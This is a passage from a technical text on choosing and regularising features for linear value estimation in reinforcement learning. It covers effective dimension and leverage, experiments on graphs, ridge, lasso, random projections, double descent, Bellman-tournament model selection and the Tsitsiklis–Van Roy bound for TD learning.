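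Such power laws arise when the target function is smooth. In one dimension, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) shows that keeping the first M terms of a Fourier series leaves a squared error of at most a constant times M^(−2s), where s measures the function's smoothness. For d input dimensions, *Some New Asymptotic Theory for Least Squares Series* (2012) uses an exponent of 2s/d and finds that the best k is of order n^(d/(d+2s)), which is the rule above with β = 2s/d. With s = 2, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many samples for one input dimension and 11 times as many for ten.

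The rule also requires the effective dimension to stay small enough for the sample to determine the weights. Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan (2011), in *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations*, study this condition using a quantity that equals the effective dimension when sampling is uniform. For the first m polynomials on an interval, this quantity is m² if the sample points are uniform, because high-degree polynomials vary most sharply near the ends. It is only 2m − 1 if the points follow the Chebyshev distribution, which puts more points there.

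Cohen and colleagues compared uniform and Chebyshev points using n noise-free samples of two functions, 1/(1 + 25x²) and |x|. The best number of polynomials grew roughly as √n with uniform points, but almost in proportion to n with Chebyshev points. In every case the fit became very inaccurate as the number of polynomials approached n. So high leverage can limit the number of useful features even when the observations have no noise.

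Similar rates hold for some reinforcement learning methods that don't use complete returns. *On Well-posedness and Minimax Optimal Rates of Nonparametric Q-function Estimation* (2022) fits action values, the expected returns after each action, with a growing set of spline or wavelet features. For sufficiently smooth action values, the largest error over all states and actions falls at the best rate possible in ordinary regression.

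### Geometric decay

If the approximation error falls as ρᵏ, where k is the number of features and ρ is below 1, the best k grows only as the logarithm of the number of samples n. With ρ = 0.8, ten times as many samples raise the best k by about ten.

Le Lan and colleagues turn this into a sample-size result. Let k̄ be the smallest number of features with an approximation error of at most ε, and suppose that the effective dimension is close to the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most 4ε if n is at least a constant times the larger of

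max(σ²/ε, 1) × k̄ log(k̄/δ) and √(k̄S) × log(1/δ).

For geometric decay, k̄ is at most log(1/ε)/(1 − ρ), rounded up. The required sample size then grows no faster than √S, whereas with one-hot features it is proportional to S.

The guarantee based on Markov's inequality has no √S. Suppose that ρ = 0.8, ε = 0.01, σ² = 1 and all leverages are equal. Then k̄ is 21, and about 68,000 samples (32 × 21 × (1 + 1/0.01)) are enough for an excess risk of 0.04 with 95% probability, however many states there are. With one-hot features and a million states, the leading formula gives 25 million samples for an average error of 0.04.

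### Experiments on five graphs

Le Lan and colleagues compared five environments, each with 400 states, a uniformly random walk and γ = 0.99. In the fully connected graph, every state leads to every other, and in the star, a central state connects to 399 corners. In the disconnected graph, every state leads only to itself. The other two are a 20 × 20 grid and a 20 × 20 torus, which is a grid with opposite edges joined.

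The experiments on the fully connected graph, grid and torus used rewards drawn from a normal distribution, 300 start states sampled with replacement, and one observed return per sample. The weights were fitted by least squares, using the top k singular vectors of the successor representation as features. The reported result is the median excess risk over 10 repeats. An appendix covers the star and disconnected graphs and other rewards.

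| Graph | Singular values | Effective dimension | Excess risk with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | One large, the rest equal | High after the first feature | Lowest at k = 1 |
| Star | 996, then 398 equal to 1, then 0.05 | High | High at k = 1 |
| Disconnected | All 100 | High | Highest of all the graphs |
| Grid | Gradual decline | Well above k | Higher than on the torus |
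| Torus | Gradual decline | Close to k | Lowest at an intermediate k |

The number of features needed depends on the reward as much as on the graph. If every state of the fully connected graph gives the same reward, one constant feature represents V exactly. On the star, one feature also works well if all the corners give the same reward. But if the corners' rewards differ, their values differ too, and representing them takes nearly one feature per corner.

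Le Lan and colleagues suggest that extra features on the fully connected graph are misleading because the first one captures most of the graph's symmetry. The leading formula gives a more direct explanation. Suppose the rewards are independent with variance 1. The next state is almost uniformly random, so V(s) is close to r(s) plus a constant. Each feature after the first therefore removes on average only about 1/400 of the remaining misfit, or 0.0025. The later rewards give the return a variance of about γ²/(1 − γ²) ≈ 49, so with 300 samples each feature adds at least 49/300 ≈ 0.16 to the estimation error. A second feature becomes worthwhile only at about 20,000 samples.

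The high effective dimension of this graph depends partly on which singular vectors the numerical routine happens to return. All the singular vectors after the first share the same singular value, so the routine can return any perpendicular set of them. At k = 2, the effective dimension is 201 if the second vector contrasts two individual states, but 2 if it is +1 in half of the states and −1 in the other half. The disconnected graph has this ambiguity starting with the first feature.

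Ties cause further trouble when the agent has to learn the features. The full error bound of Giorgi and colleagues for learned Laplacian eigenvectors contains the term

‖v‖ √(2η/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)),

where η measures how far the learned features are from minimising the training objective. If λₖ and λₖ₊₁ are equal the bound becomes infinite, so k should fall at a gap between eigenvalues.

Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, address the tail of equal singular values. They argue that a small number of features can't approximate the successor representation well, and propose skipping the first j steps, which replaces Ψ with PʲΨ. On the fully connected graph, skipping one step leaves one singular value of 100 and reduces the other 399 from about 1 to 0.0025. In their maze experiments, agents that had to reach various goals performed best with j greater than zero.

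Dubail and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the number of features that combines singular values with leverage. Let ξ be the maximum over states s of Σⱼ τⱼfⱼ(s)², where τⱼ and fⱼ are the singular values and left singular vectors of the shifted matrix, scaled so that each fⱼ² averages 1. The error in any row of the approximation is at most √(τₖ₊₁ξ), so keeping every singular value of at least ε²/ξ limits the error in each row to at most ε. This bound holds for every state, whereas the approximation error for V is an average over states.

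### Why the torus and the grid differ

The grid and torus have almost the same singular values but different effective dimensions. One dimension is enough to show why.

On a ring of S states, which is a one-dimensional torus, the singular vectors are a constant vector and pairs of waves, √(2/S) cos(2πjs/S) and √(2/S) sin(2πjs/S). Because cos² + sin² = 1, each pair adds 2/S to the leverage of every state, and the constant vector adds 1/S. When k is odd, the features are the constant vector and complete pairs, so every state has leverage k/S and the effective dimension is k, the lowest possible value.

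Le Lan and colleagues reach this result with complex waves, whose entries all have absolute value 1/√S, and set aside the difference between real and complex vectors. With real features and an even k, the last cosine is included without its matching sine. That cosine adds 2/S to the leverage at its peaks and nothing at its zeros, so the effective dimension is k + 1, which is why it was 3 for two features on the four-state ring.

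Suppose the ring is cut open to form a chain, and a walker that bumps into an end stays where it is. The singular vectors are again a constant and cosines, √(2/S) cos(πj(s − ½)/S), but there are no sines to even out their squares. All the slow cosines are close to their maximum or minimum at the ends, so the leverage there is about (2k − 1)/S, and the effective dimension is nearly twice that of the ring. The singular values hardly change: the k-th is 1/(1 − γ cos(π(k − 1)/S)) on the chain, which equals the ring's k-th singular value whenever k is odd.

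In two dimensions the features are products of these waves, so the effect is stronger in the corners. On the torus, the 25 waves with at most two cycles in each direction have an effective dimension of exactly 25. On a 20 × 20 grid with the same rule for bumping into walls, the 25 products of the five slowest cosines in each direction have an effective dimension of about 75. In the grid used by Le Lan and colleagues, edge states have fewer neighbours instead, but the corners are affected in a similar way.

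*Random sampling of bandlimited signals on graphs* (Puy, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) describes the same pattern for Laplacian eigenvectors. On a grid whose opposite edges are joined, every state has the same leverage as long as eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue are either all kept or all dropped. If the edges are not joined, leverage is mostly constant but rises near the boundary.

Leverage probably explains only part of the grid's higher excess risk. It does not change the main noise term, kσ²/n, and affects the risk only through the misfit and through gaps in the sample. With 300 samples, a given corner has a 47% chance of never appearing. The value functions and return variances also differ between the grid and the torus, and the experiment does not separate their effects from that of leverage.

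### Calculating the best k on a ring and a torus

For random rewards, the leading formula predicts the best k without a simulation. Let the rewards be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of V(s)² is then (1/S) Σⱼ τⱼ². To find the average squared return, write it as a double sum over time steps t and u. A pair of steps contributes only if the walker is in the same state at both, so the expected squared return is

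(2g − 1)/(1 − γ²), with g = (1/S) Σⱼ τⱼ.

Here g is the expected discounted number of visits to the starting state. Subtracting the average of V(s)² from the expected squared return gives the average variance σ² of the returns. The results for 400 states with γ = 0.99 are as follows.

| | Ring | 20 × 20 torus |
|---|---|---|
| Average of V² | 356 | 41 |
| Average return variance σ² | 306 | 127 |
| Best k for n = 300 | 37 | 9 |
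| Approximation error at that k | 14.2 | 4.4 |
| Estimation error at that k | 39.5 | 3.9 |
| Best k for n = 4,800 | about 80 | 37 |

These predictions agree with the experiments of Le Lan and colleagues, who found an intermediate best k on both graphs, with a smaller k and a lower excess risk on the two-dimensional torus. Both are lower on the torus because fewer features capture most of V there. The 21st singular value is 7.8 on the torus, compared with 45 on the ring. The minimum is fairly flat, and on the ring any odd k from 29 to 45 gives a total error within about 7% of the lowest.

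The last row of the table also tests the growth rule. On a d-dimensional torus, the Laplacian eigenvalue λₖ grows roughly as k^(2/d). When λₖ is much larger than 1 − γ but still small, τₖ² falls roughly as k^(−4/d), and the sum of the discarded τⱼ² falls as k^(1 − 4/d), so β = 3 for the ring and β = 1 for the two-dimensional torus. With 16 times as many samples, the best k should therefore double on the ring and quadruple on the torus, and it does, almost exactly.

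### Theoretical curves and the limits of the theorem

Le Lan and colleagues compared their measurements with a simplified theoretical curve,

A + d_eff/n + (d_eff/n²) maxₛ ε(s)².

The theoretical curve omits the theorem's constants and logarithms. It also omits the noise variance and uses d_eff instead of k in the noise term, so high effective dimension adds more error in the curve than in the theorem. The measured and theoretical curves had similar shapes but different best values of k.

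The missing noise variance could account for much of that difference. The appendix scales the normal rewards so that the largest is 1, which gives them a variance of about 0.1 and the returns on the torus a variance of about 13. The simplified curve uses 1 instead, so it understates the estimation error that each extra feature adds. For 300 samples, its minimum on the torus is at about k = 37, compared with 9 from the leading formula.

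The theorem covers very little of the experiment. Even if the effective dimension equals k, its condition for δ = 0.05 is n ≥ 8k log(120k), which requires 256 samples for k = 5 and 316 for k = 6. With 300 samples, the theorem therefore applies only up to k = 5, where its bound on the misfit's contribution is 26 times the approximation error. The experiments support the theorem's qualitative account of effective dimension, but they do not test its numerical bound.

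Le Lan and colleagues kept k at or below n/2 = 150. A sample of 300 draws from 400 states contains only about 211 distinct states, and least squares can't determine more weights than that.

Adding still more features can make the error fall again. *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) studies a least-squares version of temporal-difference learning with random nonlinear features. On a small taxi-driving task with 5,000 observed transitions and 310 distinct visited states, the true Bellman error first followed a U shape as the number of features grew, then peaked at about 310 features and fell again. The Bellman error on the observed transitions had no such peak, so the training data alone would not have revealed the problem. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, and visiting more of the states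 both reduced the peak.

### Four kinds of features in four rooms

Le Lan and colleagues also compared four kinds of features on a grid of four rooms joined by doors: the top singular vectors of the successor representation, the Krylov basis, random features, and features from a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are close to each other. They plotted excess risk and effective dimension against approximation error.

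| Features | Use the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successor representation | No | Generalised well, but with a higher approximation error than the two kinds that use the reward |
| Krylov basis | Yes | Lowest effective dimension and excess risk when the approximation error was small |
| Bisimulation metric | Yes | Lower approximation error than the successor representation |
| Random | No | Very high approximation error |

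At a given approximation error, features with a lower effective dimension had a lower excess risk. The theorem predicts this, but the number of features may also have contributed. Some kinds of features need a larger number than others to reach the same approximation error, and using more features increases the error from noise.

The layout of the rooms helps the successor representation because its slowest patterns are nearly constant within each room, so samples anywhere in a room help to estimate the values there. Puy and colleagues analyse the extreme case of completely separate rooms, with one feature per room. The leverage of each state is then 1 divided by the number of states in its room. States in rooms of similar size have similar leverage, but one very small room would give its states high leverage and raise the effective dimension.

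The Krylov basis depends on the reward, so the agent has to rebuild it when the goal moves. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) instead uses eigenvectors of a random walk over state-action pairs. When the reward changes, the agent only needs to fit new weights to the immediate reward. Multiplying each weight by 1/(1 − γα), where α is the eigenvalue of its feature, then gives the weights for the random walk's action values.

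Côté-Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a maze with 84 open cells and a goal that alternated between two locations. Their eigenvector agent stayed close to the maximum return after every change, while two agents that learned with neural networks lost most of their return each time. The neural networks received images of the maze, whereas the eigenvector agent received its current cell, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features. They also cite a broader 2023 comparison by Touati and co-authors, in which Laplacian eigenvectors ranked second overall. The best method, forward-backward representations, learns the features and their expected future totals together.

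## Selecting and regularising features from data

The calculations so far used V and the noise variance σ² to find the best number of features. An agent knows neither, so it has to choose or restrict its features from the same kind of noisy data it uses to fit the weights.

### Held-out returns

Suppose an agent has fitted one prediction for each number of features and has set some returns aside. It can score each prediction by its average squared error on those returns. The expected score is the population risk, and the average variance of the returns cancels when the agent compares two predictions:

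R(v₁) − R(v₂) = ‖v₁ − V‖² − ‖v₂ − V‖².

With enough held-out returns, the scores therefore rank predictions by excess risk, even though the agent can't compute that risk. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) notes that this kind of check works for any candidate value function.

On the ring, the best constant prediction and the best prediction from two features differ in excess risk by 0.125. On a single held-out return, the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.51. The average difference therefore needs nearly 70 held-out returns to reach twice its standard error.

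Cross-validation avoids setting data aside permanently. *Adaptive Lambda Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning* (2016) refits the weights with one trajectory left out, scores them on the returns in that trajectory, and repeats this for every trajectory. It leaves out whole trajectories rather than single returns because neighbouring returns in a trajectory share most of their rewards. The method uses these scores to tune how strongly the learner relies on bootstrapping, but they can also be used to compare feature sets.

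### Why held-out one-step errors mislead

Many datasets contain only single transitions, each with a state s, a reward r and a next state s′. It is tempting to score a prediction v by its squared one-step error, (v(s) − r − γv(s′))². Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write the expected score as the mean squared Bellman error plus

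Σₛ μ(s) Var(r + γv(s′) | s).

This variance depends on v, so it doesn't cancel in a comparison. It is smaller for flatter predictions, which vary less between possible next states.

On the ring, the true value function V has a Bellman error of zero but an expected score of 0.101, all of it from the variance. The prediction (2.908, 2.368, 2.355, 2.368), which roughly halves the difference between states 1 and 3, has a lower expected score of 0.056. Its excess risk is 0.025, yet more held-out data would only make the agent more likely to choose it over V.

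An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error needs two independent next states from the same s, so that the product of the two one-step errors has the right mean. The difficulty of getting the second next state is called the double-sampling problem. A simulator can provide it, but a log of past experience usually can't.

Even the exact Bellman error can rank predictions wrongly. Adding 1 to every value on the ring gives a squared Bellman error of 0.01 and an excess risk of 1. Alternately adding and subtracting 0.1 around the ring gives a larger squared Bellman error, 0.036, but a smaller excess risk, 0.01.

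*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi et al., 2023) developed a more accurate estimator of the mean squared Bellman error and used it successfully to choose policies for tasks including Atari games. Such estimators usually fit an extra regression for each candidate. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that choosing the function class for an auxiliary regression involves the same tradeoff between approximation and estimation error as the original problem.

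### Ridge regression

Choosing k keeps or drops each feature completely. Ridge regression keeps all the features but limits their weights, by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ (φ(sᵢ)ᵀw − yᵢ)² + λ|w|²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated, which leaves |w|² unchanged, and let ρⱼ be the mean square of the j-th rotated feature. If the sample contains the states in exactly the proportions μ, ridge multiplies the j-th least-squares weight by the shrinkage factor

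ρⱼ/(ρⱼ + λ).

A feature with ρⱼ far above λ hardly changes, and one with ρⱼ far below λ almost disappears. Let aⱼ² be the mean square of the j-th feature's contribution to the best prediction Φw⋆. The average estimation error is then

Σⱼ (λ/(ρⱼ + λ))² aⱼ² + (σ²/n) Σⱼ (ρⱼ/(ρⱼ + λ))².

The first sum is the error from shrinking useful weights, and the second is the error from the remaining noise. The approximation error doesn't change because the features have the same span.

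As an example, suppose the four features on the ring are the columns of the successor representation Ψ, so the weights estimate the rewards. The agent has 40 returns with variance 1, spread evenly over the states. The values of ρⱼ are τⱼ²/4, or 25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.069. With λ = 0.1, the shrinkage factors are 0.996, 0.714, 0.714 and 0.409.

| Method | Average excess risk |
|---|---|
| Least squares, all four features | 0.100 |
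| Constant and the contrast between states 1 and 3 | 0.067 |
| Constant and the contrast between states 2 and 4 | 0.192 |
| Ridge, all four features, λ = 0.1 | 0.071 |

Ridge does nearly as well as the best pair, and it doesn't require choosing between two contrasts with the same singular value. This result depends on how the features are scaled. With one-hot features, every ρⱼ is 1/4, so ridge shrinks all four values towards zero by the same factor and doesn't favour smooth predictions.

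The ridge degrees of freedom are the sum of the shrinkage factors. They fall from k towards 0 as λ grows, and equal 2.83 in this example. Unlike effective dimension, they depend on λ and the scale of the features. The indicator of one state among 1,000 has an effective dimension of 1,000, but it has 0.5 ridge degrees of freedom when λ = 0.001.

### Sparse selection

The lasso replaces the ridge penalty with λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, which can make weights exactly zero. If the features are uncorrelated in the sample and have mean square 1, it shrinks every least-squares weight by λ/2, stopping at zero. With the ring's singular vectors scaled this way, the best weights have sizes 2.5, 0.354, 0 and 0.132. Without noise, setting λ = 0.4 changes them to 2.3, 0.154, 0 and 0. The lasso keeps the right pair, but shrinking their weights adds 0.08 to the excess risk, which is more than the error of the best pair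 in the table. Refitting the selected features without the penalty removes this added risk.

Hao, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Feature Selection Makes Batch Reinforcement Learning More Sample Efficient*, analyse the lasso when only q of d candidate features matter. They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in those q features, which is stronger than assuming a sparse value function. They also assume that the reward function is known and that the data come from independent episodes.

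The data must also separate the relevant features from the others. For any set of at most q features, consider the weight vectors whose weights outside the set have a total absolute value at most three times that of the weights inside. The restricted eigenvalue C is the smallest ratio, over all such sets and vectors, of the mean squared prediction to the sum of squared weights inside the set. C must be positive, so no such vector with non-zero weights inside the set can predict zero at every data point.

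Their method repeatedly fits a lasso regression to one-step targets, using fresh data each time. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error in the policy's estimated value from a given starting distribution is at most of order

(1/C) √(q² log(d/δ) / (n(1 − γ)⁵)).

They compare this with an earlier bound for models that aren't sparse, √(d/(C_d n(1 − γ)⁴)), where d is the number of candidate features and C_d is the smallest eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix. In the sparse bound, d appears only inside a logarithm, but there is an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) under the root. If both eigenvalues are 1, q = 5, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the sparse bound is smaller, ignoring constants, only when there are more than about 2,700 candidate features.

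Hao and colleagues also analyse selection followed by refitting. A group lasso predicts the next state's features from the current ones and drops a current feature only if it helps predict none of the next state's features. If every relevant feature has a strong enough effect, the procedure keeps all of them and selects at most a constant times q features. The error bound after refitting nearly matches the best possible rate and depends on how well the data cover the target policy, measured with the selected features. In a test on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must be driven uphill, the lasso version had a lower error than ordinary fitting with 800 features.

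*Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) applies the sparse model to agents that explore. It notes that adding unnecessary features keeps the environment linear but can dramatically increase the number of samples needed to find a good policy.

The strength of the penalty must also be chosen from the data. *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2012) argues that standard cross-validation isn't available for sparse temporal-difference methods, because value estimation has no risk that can be evaluated on new samples, and proposes a heuristic version. This objection applies when the agent has only transitions. If the agent has complete returns, it can use the squared error on held-out returns as the risk.

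### Random projections

Another way to reduce d features to k is to take k random linear combinations of them. *Compressed Least-Squares Regression* (Maillard and Munos, 2009) draws a k-by-d matrix A with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1/k, and uses Aφ(s) as the new feature vector. Ordinary least squares then fits k weights.

The method works because random projections roughly preserve inner products. With weights Aw⋆, the prediction from the new features is (Aφ(s))ᵀ(Aw⋆), whose mean over random matrices is φ(s)ᵀw⋆. For normal entries, its variance is at most 2|φ(s)|²|w⋆|²/k. Averaged over states, the projection therefore adds at most 2M/k to the expected approximation error, where M is |w⋆|² times the average of |φ(s)|². Maillard and Munos prove a version that holds with high probability when k ≥ 15 log(8n/δ), with 8 log(8n/δ) in place of 2 and a small correction.

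In return, the noise part of the estimation error falls from about dσ²/n to kσ²/n. The sum kσ²/n + 2M/k is smallest at

k = √(2Mn/σ²), where it equals 2√(2Mσ²/n).

The best k grows as √n, as in the earlier rule for an approximation error that falls as 1/k. With 5,000 features, 10,000 samples, σ² = 1 and M = 10, the best k is about 447. The noise and added approximation error then total 0.089, compared with 0.5 for the leading noise term with all 5,000 features. If there are fewer than about 900 original features, keeping them all is better by this calculation.

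The saving depends on M staying small as d grows, which Maillard and Munos show is possible for smooth functions. If a function's coefficients in an orthonormal basis fall at least as fast as j^(−a) with a > 1, suitable scaling of the basis functions keeps M below a constant that does not depend on d. *Linear regression with random projections* extends the approach to infinitely many original features and bounds the approximation error by a term of order log(k)/k for suitable functions.

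*LSTD with Random Projections* (Ghavamzadeh, Lazaric and colleagues, 2010) applies random projection to least-squares temporal-difference learning from a single trajectory of n states. It bounds the distance to V instead of its square. Projecting d features down to k reduces the estimation error from order √(d/n) to √(k/n) but adds an approximation error of order √(1/k), so the best k is again of order √n. The bound covers the error only at the visited states, and it is looser when the projected features are nearly linearly dependent at those states.

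The projection also saves computation. For a problem with 100,000 features and 10,000 samples, projecting to k = 100 features reduces the estimated operation count by a factor of about 11,000. *Finite Sample Analysis of LSTD with Random Projections and Eligibility Traces* (2018) extends the method to learners that combine one-step and longer returns. In all these methods the best k depends on unknown quantities such as |w⋆|, so an agent still has to tune it.

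### Double descent

All the methods above limit how much the features can fit. But the error can fall again if the agent keeps adding features, as in the earlier taxi experiment. Once there are more weights than samples, many weight vectors can fit the returns exactly, so least squares needs a rule for choosing one, usually to take the shortest.

Suppose the features are normally distributed and uncorrelated, have mean square 1, and can represent V. For k < n − 1, the average noise error is σ²k/(n − k − 1), as before. For k > n + 1, the same argument applied to the n-by-n matrix of inner products between samples gives σ²n/(k − n − 1). This error falls as k grows because the shortest solution spreads each sample's noise over more weights, so less of it affects the prediction at a new state.

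However, the fitted weights can only be combinations of the n observed feature vectors, so the fit also loses, on average, a fraction 1 − n/k of |w⋆|². For 100 samples, the two errors are as follows.

| Features | Noise error | Share of \|w⋆\|² lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25σ² | 0 |
| 90 | 10σ² | 0 |
| 110 | 11σ² | 9% |
| 200 | 1.0σ² | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 90% |

The second fall therefore doesn't guarantee a lower total error than a small feature set would give. The loss is smaller if V depends mostly on a few features with much larger mean squares than the rest, because the shortest solution fits those first.

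In reinforcement learning, the peak can occur far below the number of samples because the agent revisits states. Brellmann and colleagues found it at the number of distinct visited states in a synthetic environment, on a 20 × 20 grid and in the taxi task. Both the Bellman error and the error in the values peaked there. Changing the discount from 0 to 0.99 had little effect on the peak.

In their theory, the numbers of features and visited states grow together in a fixed ratio. The error in this limit equals that of a ridge fit with infinitely many features, plus a correction that causes most of the peak. The correction becomes small when features far outnumber visited states, and the peak disappears when the agent has visited every state. Least squares on returns suggests why, because a fit with at least as many independent features as visited states reproduces the average return in each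 visited state. Extra features can then change predictions only in unvisited states.

The rule that there is one best k therefore applies only when k is well below the number of distinct visited states. Beyond the error peak, k no longer measures how freely the model can fit noise, and the scale of the features and the penalty matter more. An agent that stops adding features when the held-out error first rises will never test the larger sets. Held-out returns can still be used to compare small and large sets if they include returns from states missing from the training data.

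### Bellman tournaments

An agent that has only sampled transitions can avoid the double-sampling problem by multiplying the one-step error by a function f(s), called a critic, instead of squaring it. Averaging this product over transitions gives an unbiased estimate of the average of f times the Bellman error. For the true value function, this average is zero for every critic. It is hard to choose critics that reveal the errors of other candidate value functions.

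*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the candidates themselves as critics. For each candidate, its method, LSTD-Tournament, finds the critic that gives the average furthest from zero, then selects the candidate for which that average is closest to zero. If the true value function is among the candidates, the error in the policy's estimated value falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The guaranteed error bound for BVFT, an earlier tournament method, falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples instead of four.

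The constant in Liu and colleagues' guarantee grows without limit as two candidates get closer to being proportional. Nearly proportional candidates are common in feature selection, because fits with k and k + 1 features often give almost the same prediction.

Van der Laan and colleagues use differences between candidates as critics. The reason is that the error Δ = v − V is itself an ideal critic for v. The Bellman error of v equals (I − γP)Δ up to sign, and if the states follow the policy's stationary distribution,

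|⟨Δ, (I − γP)Δ⟩| ≥ (1 − γ)‖Δ‖².

A candidate close to V therefore supplies a nearly ideal critic for every other candidate. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation, compares candidates i and j using h = vᵢ − vⱼ and gives i the score

|average of h(s)(vᵢ(s) − r − γvᵢ(s′))| − ¼ |average of h(s)(h(s) − γh(s′))|.

The method selects the candidate whose highest score is lowest. The penalty matters when no candidate equals V, because even the best candidate has a Bellman error, and without the penalty a very poor opponent could inflate that candidate's score. The first term grows in proportion to h and the penalty grows with the square of h, so the penalty limits the influence of distant opponents. In the ring example with unlimited data, the highest score is 0 for V and 0.019 for the flatter prediction, so the method selects V.

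The guarantee requires validation data independent of the fitting, bounded candidates and a condition called coercivity: for every difference h between a candidate and the best one, |⟨h, (I − γP)h⟩| must be at least κ‖h‖² for some κ > 0. This holds with κ = 1 − γ when the data come from the policy's own stationary distribution, but it can fail for data from another policy. If the transitions come from one long run, the run must also forget its past at a rate g, which equals 1 for independent transitions. With K candidates, v* the best of them and v̂ the selected one, the bound is

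‖v̂ − V‖ ≤ ‖v* − V‖ + (2/κ)‖v* − r − γPv*‖ + (c/κ)√(log(12K/δ)/(ng)),

with probability at least 1 − δ and a constant c that doesn't depend on n or K. Similar candidates do not weaken it. But the second term remains even with unlimited data. With γ = 0.9 and data from the policy itself, the first two terms together can reach 39 times the distance from v* to V. Held-out Monte Carlo returns have no such factor, because with unlimited data they select v* itself.

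Van der Laan and colleagues tested the selectors with 3,200 validation transitions. Two groups of tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Each case had 15 candidates, which Liu and colleagues had built from altered versions of the simulator. The third group used DeepOPE, a benchmark of four simulated robots, with 60 learned candidates per case. The table gives the mean absolute error in the policy's value, which for DeepOPE is divided by the range of values across the benchmark's policies.

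| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

Both tournaments beat the squared one-step error in every group. On DeepOPE they were almost equal, and both missed the policy's value by more than half the range. These errors come from both poor selection and inaccurate candidates, and no selector can make the candidates more accurate.

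## Temporal-difference learning: when the fitted target is not the best approximation

Temporal-difference (TD) learning in effect fits the weights by using the features themselves as critics of the one-step error. It looks for weights that make this error average to zero when multiplied by any feature. These weights can be much less noisy than weights fitted to Monte Carlo returns, but even with unlimited data they usually differ from the best weights w⋆.

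### Bootstrapping and the TD fixed point

Suppose the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r. Bootstrapping uses the current prediction for s′ in place of all later rewards. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, the target r + γφ(s′)ᵀw is then available immediately at each step. The TD error is the target minus the current prediction,

δ = r + γφ(s′)ᵀw − φ(s)ᵀw.

The basic algorithm adds a small multiple of δφ(s) to the weights after every transition. The weights stop drifting when δφ(s) averages to zero, which gives k linear equations:

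E[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ] w = E[φ(s)r].

We assume the states follow the policy's stationary distribution μ, which also defines the distances and projections below. The solution's prediction v̄ is the TD fixed point, which satisfies v̄ = Π(r + γPv̄).

Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), which Bradtke and Barto introduced in 1996, replaces the expectations with sums over n observed transitions:

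ŵ = (Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)(φ(sᵢ) − γφ(sᵢ′))ᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)rᵢ.

LSTD doesn't minimise the squared one-step error, so it avoids that criterion's preference for flat predictions.

On the four-state ring, the constant feature gives the TD equation (1 − 0.9)w = 0.25. Its solution, 2.5, is also the best constant approximation. TD does worse when the feature is the indicator of state 1. The walker always moves from state 1 to a state where this feature is 0, so the bootstrapped part of the target is always zero. TD therefore predicts only the immediate reward, 1, for state 1, while the best weight is the state's true value, 3.132.

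### Three sources of error

The error of a fitted TD prediction has three parts:

Φŵ − V = (Φŵ − v̄) + (v̄ − ΠV) + (ΠV − V).

The sampling error Φŵ − v̄ shrinks as the data grow. The fixed-point gap v̄ − ΠV doesn't depend on the sample, and neither does the misfit, whose mean square is the approximation error. Both the sampling error and the gap lie in the span of the features, so they are perpendicular to the misfit and

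‖Φŵ − V‖² = ‖(Φŵ − v̄) + (v̄ − ΠV)‖² + ‖ΠV − V‖².

The first term on the right is the estimation error. As the dataset grows, it tends to zero for least squares on returns, but to ‖v̄ − ΠV‖² for TD. On a single dataset, the sampling error can partly cancel the gap v̄ − ΠV or add to it. In large samples this interaction averages out to leading order, so the average total squared error is approximately the sum of the average squared sampling error, the squared gap ‖v̄ − ΠV‖² and the approximation error ‖ΠV − V‖².

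With the indicator feature on the ring, the approximation error is 3.941 and the squared gap is 2.132²/4 = 1.136. The reward in state 1 is always 1, so there is no sampling error once the agent has visited that state. TD then settles immediately on a prediction with a squared error of 5.077, or 1.29 times the approximation error. This ratio can be much larger for other features and rewards.

### The bound of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy

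Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bounded the ratio in 1997. Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations*, give the argument in a few lines. Since V = r + γPV, the best prediction is ΠV = Π(r + γPV). Subtracting this from the fixed-point equation gives

v̄ − ΠV = γΠP(v̄ − V).

A projection can't lengthen a vector, and under the stationary weighting neither can P. The gap is therefore at most γ times as long as v̄ − V. By Pythagoras's theorem, with A for the approximation error,

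‖v̄ − V‖² = ‖v̄ − ΠV‖² + A ≤ γ²‖v̄ − V‖² + A,

and rearranging gives

‖v̄ − V‖² ≤ A/(1 − γ²).

The approximation factor is thus at most 5.3 for γ = 0.9, about 50 for γ = 0.99 and about 500 for γ = 0.999. The same two facts imply that the fixed point exists and is unique, because each projected update multiplies the distance between any two predictions by at most γ. The step involving P relies on the stationary weighting, so the guarantee can fail when the data come from another policy.

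### The factor for one feature

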